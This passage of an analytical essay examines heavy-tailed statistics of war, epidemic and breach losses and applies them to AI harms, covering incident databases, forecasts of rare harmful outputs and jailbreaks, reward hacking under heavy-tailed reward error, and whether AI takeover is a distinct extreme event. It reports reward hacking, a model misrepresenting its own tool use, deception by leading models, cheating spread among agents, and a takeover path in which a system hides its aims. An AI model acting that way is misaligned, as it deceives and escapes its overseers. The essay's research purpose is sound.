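Other choices matter more, such as whether to scale war deaths by world population. The Three Kingdoms wars in third-century China killed about 38 million people, or about 19% of the world's population. Scaled to the 2015 population, that is about 1.35 billion deaths, compared with about 230 million for the Second World War. Scaling barely changes the exponent, to 0.63, but it makes war appear to have become less deadly. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, objects that dividing by world population assumes everyone contributes equally to every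 war, which would mean that doubling Canada's population makes a war in Yemen deadlier.

Historians also group fighting under names such as "the Mongol invasions", which joins campaigns many decades apart into one large event. The choice of unit can change the exponent greatly. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) gives exponents of about 0.5 to 0.7 for whole wars but about 1.5 for individual events within a war. If every war consisted of a similar number of events drawn from the same distribution, the totals would also have an exponent of about 1.5. The heavier tail for whole wars must therefore come from differences between wars. The paper's model reproduces it by letting the exponent for events vary from war to war.

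Growth histories give a better idea of a tail's cause. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) reports a median of 7,900 battle deaths for interstate wars and 684 for the 264 civil wars it studies. It links the difference to escalation. Civil wars tend to calm down once they become very large, while interstate wars can keep intensifying. We would expect this pattern if containment improves with size in civil wars but not in interstate wars.

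A tail this heavy makes trends very hard to detect. From 1940 to 2003 only five wars began that killed more than about 26,600 people in battle, compared with 19 from 1823 to 1939. Clauset simulated histories in which the risk never changed, and 62% contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful, so this "long peace" is weak evidence for the common view that the risk has fallen. He estimates that the present pattern would have to last about another century to be statistically significant evidence of a change. The risk may still have fallen moderately, since 95 wars are too few to reveal a decline of that size. We can therefore learn very little about how likely an AI catastrophe is from a few years without one.

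### Epidemics and data breaches

The data on epidemics are sparser. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics over about 2,500 years and described the deaths as extremely heavy-tailed. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) points out that their claim implies an infinite mean, and so an exponent of 1 or less. Its reanalysis of the same data found that a power law was possible but that distributions with thinner tails could explain the deaths equally well, as one would expect with only 72 events. The case for a very heavy tail rests mostly on how infections multiply, which is a good reason to expect large epidemics but doesn't determine the exponent.

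Studies of cyber losses usually count stolen records, because companies seldom publish what a breach cost them. Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, fitted nearly a thousand breaches and estimated a tail exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and Heavy Tails*, preferred a lognormal for more than 2,000 US breaches and found no increase in their size or frequency over a decade. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *The extreme risk of personal data breaches and the erosion of privacy*, looked only at large breaches and found that the tail grew heavier, with the exponent falling from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015.

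The same paper estimated that no breach at the time could exceed about 200 million records. Hackers had already taken the details of all three billion Yahoo accounts in 2013, 15 times the estimated maximum. Yahoo disclosed the breach only in December 2016 and its full size a year later, so the largest event in the tail was missing from the paper's data.

### What AI incident records contain

Nobody appears to have published a tail fit for the amount of money lost or the number of people killed or harmed in AI incidents. The incident databases are large, but few entries quantify harm in a way that would allow a fit.

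MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates each incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) for ten types of harm. A language model assigns the ratings, using a tool that *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes as a proof of concept. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the 1,498 incidents in the tracker in June 2026. For direct financial harm, 1,166 were rated 1 and only 10 were rated 5.

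The ratings only rank incidents by harm, so they are compatible with almost any tail, including the heavy one they seem to show. A 5 could mean ten times the harm of a 4 or a million times. Even with exact dollar figures for the ten worst incidents, the estimated tail exponent would have a standard error of about a third of its value.

Giudici and colleagues also rank the harm types by how concentrated their ratings are. Environmental harm comes first, with a score of 0.461, because nearly all its ratings are the same low one. Under their formula, a harm type in which every incident had the same rating would score 0.462. This pattern is close to the opposite of a heavy tail, so the top ranking isn't a sign of rare environmental disasters. Giudici and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't mean greater severity.

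Records of self-driving car incidents also contain too few serious events to determine the shape of the tail. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), 96% of the incidents are rated negligible or minor, and only three are rated "substantial".

Two other studies from 2026 did fit tails, but for quantities other than harm. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) measured how serious the errors of 21 language models were. A stretched exponential fitted best for 13 models, a power law with a cutoff for four, an exponential for four and a pure power law for none. The severity scale had only eight levels above zero, so the study explicitly makes no claim about extreme errors. Serious errors on a test also cause harm only if someone acts on them.

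In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) grouped 264,776 news reports into 54,386 AI incidents and fitted a power law with an exponent of 2.53 to the number of reports per incident. If that is a density exponent, as is usual, the tail exponent is 1.53. The fit describes media attention rather than harm, and a chatbot that insults a celebrity may get more coverage than a benefits system that wrongly cuts off thousands of people.

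### How the records would bias a fit

Better severity figures wouldn't be enough, because the databases capture incidents selectively. Booth (2026) writes in *TIME* that reported incidents in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers build from media reports, rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. That rise may reflect both more harm and more reporters looking for it. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes underreporting of AI harms as systemic.

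Underreporting doesn't change the exponent if it affects incidents of all sizes equally, because a random sample of a power law has the same exponent. It lowers the exponent if reporters prefer large incidents. If the chance of a report is proportional to size raised to the power r, a true exponent of a becomes a − r in the records. Suppose journalists always report an incident that harms 10,000 people but only 1% of those that harm one person, with a steady rise in between. Then r is 1/2, and a true exponent of 1.5 becomes 1.0 in the records. Concealment can have the opposite effect, as the Yahoo breach shows, if companies have the most reason to hide their worst failures.

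The editors of incident databases also have to decide what counts as one incident. According to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), the AI Incident Database treats a later event with similar causes and harms as a "variant" of an earlier one. A thousand similar frauds could therefore be one entry or a thousand, depending on how editors group them. Duplicate entries for a large incident make the tail look heavier. They also make the fit look more certain than it is, because the standard error formula assumes that entries are independent.

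Merging too many reports into one incident is just as bad. In an early trial, Zhang and colleagues let matches chain together, so that if A matched B and B matched C, all three became one incident. This produced an "incident" with more than 260,000 reports, and a tail fitted to those groups would have reflected the matching rule rather than the size of real incidents. They later required every report in an incident to match every other, and the largest incident then had 151 reports.

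AI systems also change much faster than wars do. Suppose harms follow an exponential distribution, which is thin-tailed, in each of five years, but their mean triples annually from 1 to 81. If equal numbers of incidents from each year are pooled, the overall mean is about 24, and about 1% of incidents exceed ten times that. In a single exponential distribution, only about 0.005% exceed ten times the mean. The pooled data seem to have a much heavier tail than any one year does. The pooled mean would also be a poor forecast, because if the trend continued, the mean for the sixth year would be 243. Fitting each year separately would avoid the misleadingly heavy tail, but each fit would use only a fifth of the incidents.

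### Dragon kings

All these methods assume that the largest events come from the same distribution as the smaller ones. Sornette uses the term "dragon king" for an event that is too large to fit that distribution because an additional mechanism produced it.

The most convincing example of a separate mechanism behind the largest events comes from a laboratory experiment. In *Predictability and Suppression of Extreme Events in a Chaotic System*, Cavalcante and colleagues (2013) connected two nearly identical chaotic electronic circuits, which mostly stayed in step but sometimes drifted apart in a burst. The sizes of most bursts followed a power law, but the largest bursts were more common than that power law allowed. The evidence for a separate mechanism goes far beyond these few outlying points, because the researchers traced the largest bursts to a particular unstable state of the circuits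 and could predict them and stop them with a tiny nudge.

Paris is a more doubtful example of a dragon king. Sornette has cited it as one among French cities, and its urban area has about six times as many people as the next largest in France. In a power law with exponent a, the chance that the largest value is at least r times the second largest is r^(−a). With an exponent of 1, which is typical for cities, about one country in six would have a gap at least as large as France's. Centuries of centralised government may well have made Paris unusually large, but the gap is weak evidence that they did.

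Dragon kings also appear in two of the models from earlier sections. In Simon's model, the first item can be far larger than the power law for the rest implies. In the cascade model with a branching ratio of 1.1, about 18% of cascades become enormous and the rest stay small. The first ten cascades would all be small about 14% of the time, and someone who fitted a tail to those ten would put the chance of an enormous one at practically zero.

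## Why scale brings out extremes: many queries and strong optimization

The more cases there are, the larger the largest one tends to be. How much larger depends on the tail of the distribution. AI systems produce very many cases, because users send them billions of queries and training searches through many possible outputs for those that score highest.

### The largest of n draws

Suppose we draw n independent values from the same distribution. On average, one of them exceeds the size x at which P(X > x) = 1/n, so x is a rough guide to the largest value. For a power law with a minimum of 1, solving x^(−a) = 1/n gives x = n^(1/a). A standard normal tail falls roughly like e^(−x²/2), which gives x ≈ √(2 ln n). This approximation gives 3.7 for a thousand draws and 5.3 for a million, a little above the exact values in the table.

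| Distribution | Size that 1 in 1,000 exceeds | Size that 1 in 1,000,000 exceeds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard normal | 3.1 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| exponential with mean 1 | 6.9 | 13.8 | 2 |
| lognormal with median 1 and σ = 1 | 22 | 116 | 5 |
| power law with exponent 2 | 32 | 1,000 | 32 |
| power law with exponent 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Extreme value theory describes how the largest value varies around these sizes. For exponential draws, the chance that the largest is at most ln n + x is (1 − e^(−x)/n)^n, which approaches the Gumbel distribution, exp(−e^(−x)), as n grows. For a power law, the largest value divided by n^(1/a) approaches the Fréchet distribution, which also has a power-law tail. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem states that if the rescaled maximum has a stable limit, that limit belongs to the Gumbel family, the Fréchet family, or a third family that covers many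 quantities with an upper bound. Lognormal maxima also have a Gumbel limit, so a Gumbel limit doesn't imply a thin tail.

### Forecasting failures that testing misses

Rare failures can appear at scale even without a heavy tail. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that is likely to comply with a harmful request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test with a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in deployment would contain about a hundred.

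Jones, Tong and colleagues try to predict such failures from tests in which none occur, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so even a query that it nearly always refuses may have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, p. Researchers can estimate it by sampling many answers, or by calculating the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer.

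Jones and colleagues then convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and assume that the highest scores have an exponential tail. Such a tail is a straight line on a graph of the logarithm of the survival function against the score. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

Under this assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10^6, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10^4. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third, the worst query in 10,000 has a probability of about 1 in 460, the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60, and the worst in a million about 1 in 15.

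Extreme value theory makes the straight line plausible but doesn't guarantee it. For example, normally distributed scores also belong to the Gumbel family, but their line bends downward, so extending it straight would overestimate the risk.

For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores was too low in 72%.

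The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% refers to the same forecasts, the ones that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method is therefore useful for deciding what to investigate, but it can't support a precise safety limit.

### When users change what they ask

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and did not test what happens when users change their behaviour. Some changes would have a limited effect. For example, if all the riskiest queries became ten times as common, the deployment would behave like one ten times as large. In the example above, the worst of 100,000 queries would then have a probability of about 1 in 15 instead of 1 in 60.

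The forecast is much less reliable when deployment includes a kind of query that the test missed. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses an unusual format that gets a harmful answer half the time. A test of 1,000 queries would miss that format about 90% of the time, and the scores of ordinary queries would not reveal it. But 100,000 queries in deployment would include about ten in that format. Users could introduce such queries by giving a model new tools or using it for new kinds of work.

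Attackers who adapt also violate the assumption of independent draws. They revise a request after each refusal, so their later attempts may be much more dangerous than their first. When one attacker publishes a prompt that works, thousands of others can copy it.

The forecast can fail even without such changes. Schwarzer and Niekum applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a response began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they randomly split the prompts into 250 for testing and 2,050 for deployment, and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. They propose training models to have tails that are easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error by factors of about 14 and 60.

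OpenAI tested a more direct method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next response, and counted how often it misbehaved. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, however, the predictions were no more accurate on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

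The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the simulation and the real system. Changes in what users asked mattered less, but the models were successive versions of one product, so this is weak evidence about the effect of a major change in use. Direct counting is also likely to miss the rarest failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

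### Power laws from repeated tries

Users can also send the same request many times. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. But earlier studies of mathematics problems and of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) found that the average over many tasks followed a power law.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how both can be true. After k tries, most of the unsolved tasks are those with p below about 1/k. If the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(a−1), the share of such tasks is proportional to k^(−a), and so is the share that remains unsolved. Here again, a mixture of exponentials produces a power law. The number of tries a task needs then has a tail exponent of a.

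Suppose a single try succeeds 10% of the time on average. If every task has p = 0.1, about 0.003% of tasks remain unsolved after 100 tries. If p is instead spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, about 5% remain unsolved after 100 tries and 0.5% after 1,000. The tail exponent is then 1, so the mean number of tries is infinite, even though each task will eventually be solved.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. Failure rates fell exponentially on individual tasks, while the averages mostly followed power laws. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, was an exception that supports their account. It complied with every harmful request within the allowed number of tries, so it had no group of very hard requests, and its average failure rate fell faster than a power law.

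They also show that fitting the distribution of p estimates the exponent better than fitting a line to the average, with about a tenth of the relative error on artificial data. But the hardest tasks determine the exponent, and a limited test records no successes on them. Zero successes in 100 tries could mean that p is 1 in 1,000, 1 in a million or zero.

*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) proves a general version of this limit. Results from n tries per task don't determine the success rate for more than n tries, even with an unlimited number of tasks. Suppose half of all tasks succeed on a single try. If every task has a 1/2 chance of success per try, 75% will succeed within two tries, but if half the tasks always succeed and half never do, the figure stays at 50% however many tries are made. Forecasts beyond the observed number of tries therefore depend on an assumed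 distribution of success chances across tasks, and researchers need to check them against longer runs. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) checks its forecasts against runs of 10,000 tries per task.

### When the highest score is mostly error

Optimization also searches for extremes. Suppose a reward model, which is a network that scores answers, gives each answer the score

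U = V + X,

where V is the answer's true usefulness and X is an independent error. If both are standard normal, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers has an average usefulness of about 2.3, and the highest-scoring of a million about 3.4. If the error instead follows a power law with exponent 2, the figures are about 0.08 and 0.003. Searching harder then finds larger errors rather than better answers, because a very high score almost always comes from one large term, and only the error is likely to be that large.

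In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model to get high scores from a reward model trained on people's preferences. To limit the damage from scoring errors, they usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(P/Q) over the new model's outputs, where P and Q are an output's probabilities under the new and original models.

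*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail when the error is heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model's rewards follow a power law with a minimum of 1 and an exponent of 2, so the average reward is 2 and rewards above 1,000 occur once in a million outputs. A new policy (a rule for choosing outputs) that produces such rewards 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before has an average reward of about 22 and a KL divergence of about 0.08. A policy that instead produces rewards above a million once in 100,000 outputs also has an average reward of about 22, but its KL divergence is only about 0.00015. If the huge rewards are errors, neither policy is noticeably more useful than the original.

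This method does not work if the reward has an exponential tail. Raising the average reward by 10 in the same way then requires a KL divergence of about 10, however high the threshold, because rewards above the threshold are so improbable under the original model.

The theorem requires the original model's rewards to have a heavy tail with a finite mean. If true usefulness has a thin tail, the huge rewards must come from error, which need not be independent of usefulness. The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues consider the failure likely when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed value, but less likely with an ordinary penalty, where reward and divergence may both keep growing. They note that bounding the reward prevents the failure, but can cause other problems if the true goal is unbounded, as with trading profits.

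They also prove that if error and usefulness are independent and thin-tailed, and usefulness has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises usefulness without limit. But independence probably fails in practice. For example, if a reward model makes errors only on mediocre answers, those answers can get the highest scores even when error and usefulness are both thin-tailed. Thin tails therefore rule out one kind of failure but don't rule out reward hacking in general.

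### Measuring and stretching the tails of rewards

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B. Starling's rewards looked roughly normally distributed on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, as did the Pythia model's on random text. Starling's rewards on random text were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for text that would get unusually high rewards, but found none worth exploiting. If a model produced the best of these texts 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.35.

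This is evidence against catastrophic failure in those two models, but it is limited, because samples of this size can't reveal a text that appears once in a billion outputs. More than 10^2000 texts are possible, so no search can cover them all.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, made the reward tails heavier by raising rewards to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. This preserves the ranking of answers but makes the extremes much larger. During training with a KL penalty, the transformed reward generally kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model rose at first and then collapsed.

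In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to exploit weaknesses in a reward model by sending raw tokens to the reward model. Such attacks can produce nonsense that gets very high rewards. Training made the upper tail of the rewards heavier, and the score from a separate reward model again rose and then fell. Rewards that look thin-tailed on ordinary text can therefore have a much heavier tail on the outputs that optimization finds. The setup was artificial, though, because the reward model did not see the prompts.

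In both experiments, the separate score was more stable when Zhang and colleagues replaced KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalizes very large increases in an output's probability more heavily. In the earlier example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 4.6 for both policies, so making huge rewards rarer no longer lets the second policy avoid the penalty. But if the rewards had a tail exponent below 2, the order-2 penalty would also shrink to zero as the threshold rose. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee covers stretched exponentials but not power laws.

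### How often and how bad

None of these results gives the distribution of harm. An elicitation probability can't exceed 1, and Jones and colleagues' forecasts treat every harmful answer to a query as equivalent. In Schaeffer and colleagues' work, the heavy-tailed quantity is the number of tries, which doesn't measure how harmful the output is. An attacker could need a million tries to get one insulting sentence. Nonsense may also earn an enormous reward without harming anybody.

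In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a response exceeds a given severity. They raise the level of severity in steps and multiply the probabilities of passing from each level to the next. If a tenth of responses pass the first level, and a tenth of those that pass each level also pass the next, the probability of passing the fourth is 1 in 10,000. They measure severity by how long or repetitive a response is, which may indicate wasted computing power but not injuries or deaths. Their estimates also varied substantially with the distribution of prompts, and they warn against reading the estimates as rates in real use.

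*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) recommends that regulators rate likelihood and severity separately, as aviation authorities do, and accept only very low probabilities for the worst outcomes. Both ratings are necessary because the worst outcome depends on both the number of failures and the tail of their severity. If one query in a million fails, a billion queries produce about 1,000 failures. The most harmful would do about 7 times the average harm if harm were exponentially distributed, but about 50 times if it followed a power law with exponent 1.1. Making failures ten times rarer would leave about 100, and the harm from the worst one would fall by about a third in the exponential case and by nearly 90% in the power-law case.

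That calculation assumes that the proportion of failures that are severe stays the same as the number of failures falls. Attackers could make this assumption false, because they have reason to keep trying longest where success would do the most damage. A safeguard that stops most casual misuse could therefore greatly reduce the number of failures while preventing few of the worst ones.

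## From heavy tails to catastrophic AI risk: the argument premise by premise

If most of the expected harm from AI lies in its worst failures, a long record of ordinary ones is weak evidence of safety. (Expected harm, or expected loss, is the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability.) Some writers on AI safety use this idea to argue that prevention should focus on catastrophes. Their argument runs as follows:

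1. Processes that generate heavy tails govern the size of AI harms.
2. AI harms so far come mostly from the body of the distribution, where events are common and fairly small.
3. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extremes that nobody has seen yet can account for most of the expected loss.
4. The past record therefore understates the expected loss, and prevention should give extra weight to extremes.

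Most of this argument comes from Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. Hendrycks sees a risk of heavy-tailed harms because one bad decision could set off a cascade among connected AI systems, such as those that control weapons. AI is also too new for its rarest failures to have appeared. Yet one such failure, like helping someone build a bioweapon, could outweigh everything else the system had done.

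The legal scholar Noam Kolt reaches a similar conclusion in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), relying less on statistics. Kolt is concerned with large harms to society, such as failures of critical infrastructure. These harms are hard to predict because AI systems often gain new abilities unexpectedly, and companies have little reason to prevent them because they would fall mostly on other people. Kolt therefore proposes that regulators give more weight to worst-case outcomes when they compare the costs and benefits of a rule.

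### What could stop a harm from growing

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy. They accept that new AI methods can appear suddenly, but they argue that benefits and risks come mainly from use, which spreads slowly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it took up at most 3.5% of working hours.

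Organisations are especially slow to adopt AI where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the health-software company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors often do because they suspect sepsis.

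Slow adoption acts as a cutoff, since a faulty system can do little direct harm where nobody uses it. But this cutoff rises as use spreads, so modest harms today don't show that harms will stay modest. *AI is not normal technology* similarly objects that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, AI won't necessarily continue to resemble earlier technologies. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further and rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly.

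Evidence from 2026 supports part of this reply. The elevenfold rise in agent work per researcher at OpenAI shows how fast adoption can be when an organisation wants it, though a hospital may take far longer than an AI company. The cheating that spread between agents in experiments didn't depend on any organisation adopting it, though warnings or honest examples sometimes slowed it.

Copying weakens another limit on harm. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer can't recall the copies after discovering a flaw. In a follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan put such models only months behind the best closed ones and accept that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to change how they work. They therefore propose to counter misuse with better defence. For example,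 programs that find security flaws at a scale no human could match have been freely available for years, and defenders have made good use of them.

Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect the transition to be painless. Attackers had the advantage for a while when computer worms first appeared, and schools, hospitals and power grids are now at real risk from attackers who use AI. Such uneven protection could itself produce a heavy tail. If nine in ten attacks meet defences that give a tail exponent of 3, and one in ten meets defences that give an exponent of 1, practically all attacks that grow a thousandfold will be ones that met the weaker defences.

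The claim that heavy-tailed processes govern AI harms is therefore most plausible for attacks and for errors that pass between agents, and least plausible for accidents inside a single cautious organisation. Nobody has yet confirmed it in any of these cases with data on the size of AI harms.

### A takeover may not be a very large incident

Most recorded AI harms are small, but this supports the argument only if catastrophes come from the same distribution, and an AI takeover might not. A fraud grows by reaching more victims, while a takeover might require steps that no ordinary incident involves, such as a system hiding its aims until nobody can stop it. A takeover would then be more like a dragon king, an extreme event produced by a different mechanism from the smaller ones, than an ordinary tail event.

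Suppose 1,000 AI incidents a year each killed at least one person, and we extended a power law fitted to their death tolls up to 8 billion deaths. With a tail exponent of 1, the chance of human extinction would be about 1 in 8 million a year. With an exponent of 0.5, it would be about 1 in 90. If an AI takeover has different causes from ordinary incidents, we can't infer its probability from either figure, and a thin tail for ordinary incidents wouldn't show that a takeover is unlikely.

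*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) mentions "robotic enslavement" alongside asteroids as an exotic tail event. The two pose very different problems for a forecaster, because astronomers can count both small and large asteroids, which are the same kind of object, while there are no small AI takeovers to count.

Some paths to catastrophe are more like ordinary harm. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover, and an accumulative one, in which many lesser harms gradually undermine institutions. Incident records are much more relevant to the accumulative kind. Even there, the main concern would be the total harm and how the harms interact, so a tail fitted to single incidents would describe only part of the risk.

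Small incidents can also be evidence about a takeover, even if they aren't small versions of one. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour. This is evidence about one step in a possible takeover, whether or not the deception caused any harm. To estimate the risk of a takeover, researchers would need to know how likely each step is, given the steps before it.

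Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment (in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions) a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could help settle the question. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project objects to treating speculative risks as a low priority. The asteroid example supports that objection, because a 2% chance was a good reason to measure the asteroid's orbit promptly. Narayanan and Kapoor also want more money for research that reduces uncertainty, so the practical disagreement is mostly about what else to do in the meantime.

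### Finite losses can rest on events nobody has seen

As with war deaths, the expected number of deaths from AI can't be infinite, because the world's population sets a limit. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, list similar limits on other kinds of loss. A firm can't lose more than it is worth, for example, and the energy an earthquake releases limits the damage it can do.

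Infinite-mean models can still be useful below such limits, but Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, warn that many familiar results fail or even reverse under them. For example, insurers pool losses because the average of many is usually steadier than a single loss. But with a tail exponent of 0.5, the average of 100 independent losses is about ten times as likely as a single loss to exceed a given large amount, as long as 100 times that amount is below the limit.

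Taleb and Cirillo have a method for estimating the mean of a bounded loss. Suppose a loss Y lies between a minimum L and a maximum H. They replace it with

φ(Y) = L − H · ln((H − Y)/(H − L)).

The transformation hardly changes losses far below the maximum, H, but stretches those near H toward infinity. If H is 7.7 billion deaths, a toll of 150 million becomes about 151.5 million, and a toll of 7 billion becomes about 18.5 billion. The transformed losses have no upper limit, so a statistician can legitimately fit a power-law tail to them. Converting the fitted tail back to the original scale gives a finite mean, called the shadow mean because it isn't directly visible in the data.

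Cirillo and Taleb applied this method to their 72 historical epidemics. About a third killed more than 200,000 people, and the tail of their transformed death tolls had an exponent of about 0.62. From this they calculated a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above that threshold, compared with an average of 13.9 million in the data.

Their figure of 20.1 million seems too low. Their formula gives that figure only with the scale parameter for the tail of the full set of epidemics, but the mean for large epidemics requires the scale parameter for large epidemics alone. They estimate that parameter at about 1.17 million, which gives a shadow mean of about 57 million. The mean for epidemics of all sizes is then about 20 million, not the 7 million they report. About 87% of that mean comes from epidemics that would kill more than 150 million people, and no epidemic in the data killed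 that many.

A lognormal fit gives a surprisingly similar answer. If we cap the fit in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* at 7.7 billion deaths, the mean is about 14 million deaths per epidemic, and about 80% of that mean comes from epidemics deadlier than any in the data.

Whether the unbounded mean is infinite therefore matters less than the dispute suggests. Both fits put the mean at roughly three to four times the historical average of 4.9 million, and both depend mainly on epidemics that have never happened. Neither estimate is precise. Cirillo and Taleb's standard error, for example, is compatible with tail exponents from about 0.4 to 1.7.

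The share of the mean that comes from unseen events varies greatly with the tail exponent. In the power-law rows below, the smallest loss is 1 and the largest possible loss is 8 billion.

| Distribution of losses | Size that 1 event in 1,000 exceeds | Mean loss | Share of the mean from events above that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| exponential with mean 1 | 6.9 | 1 | 0.8% |
| power law with exponent 2 | 32 | 2 | 3% |
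| power law with exponent 1.5 | 100 | 3 | 10% |
| power law with exponent 1 | 1,000 | 24 | 71% |
| power law with exponent 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 179,000 | 99.4% |

A record of 1,000 events has a 37% chance of containing no event above the size in the second column. Events above that size account for nearly all of the expected loss if the exponent is 0.5, but only 3% if it is 2. Unseen extremes can therefore dominate the expected loss, but a heavy tail doesn't guarantee that they will. In a power law, they dominate only if the exponent is close to 1 or lower, and nobody knows the exponent for AI harms.

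The past record can overstate the expected loss as well as understate it. With an exponent of 0.5, about 93% of records of 1,000 events would have an average below the true mean of 179,000, typically around 3,500. The other 7% would have an average above it because they include one or more enormous events.

### Uncertainty can have a heavy tail too

The economist Martin Weitzman made an argument about climate change that doesn't need a heavy-tailed process. Its main result is known as the dismal theorem. To explain the idea, Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, assumes that the logarithm of the damage is normally distributed, but that we have to estimate its average and spread from a few observations. Averaging over all the values they might have gives a Student-t distribution, which has a power-law tail.

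With ten observations, the chance of a value more than five units of spread above the average is about 1 in 2,700, compared with about 1 in 3.5 million if we knew the average and spread exactly. The ratio between these probabilities grows further out. Because the t distribution describes the logarithm of the damage, the damage grows exponentially with distance above the average, while its probability falls only as a power of that distance. The expected damage is therefore infinite, however many observations we have.

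This heavy tail comes from our uncertainty, as it did for the forecaster who was unsure of a growth rate. The true distribution may be thin-tailed. Better knowledge of how the climate responds to carbon dioxide would narrow the range of damage we consider possible.

With AI, both the severity of harms and our uncertainty about them may have heavy tails. Losses from AI-assisted fraud would vary from case to case no matter how much we knew, whereas our uncertainty about whether a particular advanced system would try to seize control comes largely from not knowing enough about that system. Weitzman's argument therefore suits takeover risk better than an argument from incident data does, but it makes the expected loss depend heavily on how people model their uncertainty.

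Suppose five forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The average is 2.2%, which is 22 times the middle estimate, and 90% of it comes from the highest estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor report that real estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They argue that these estimates have no solid basis because forecasters have neither similar past events nor precise models to work from.

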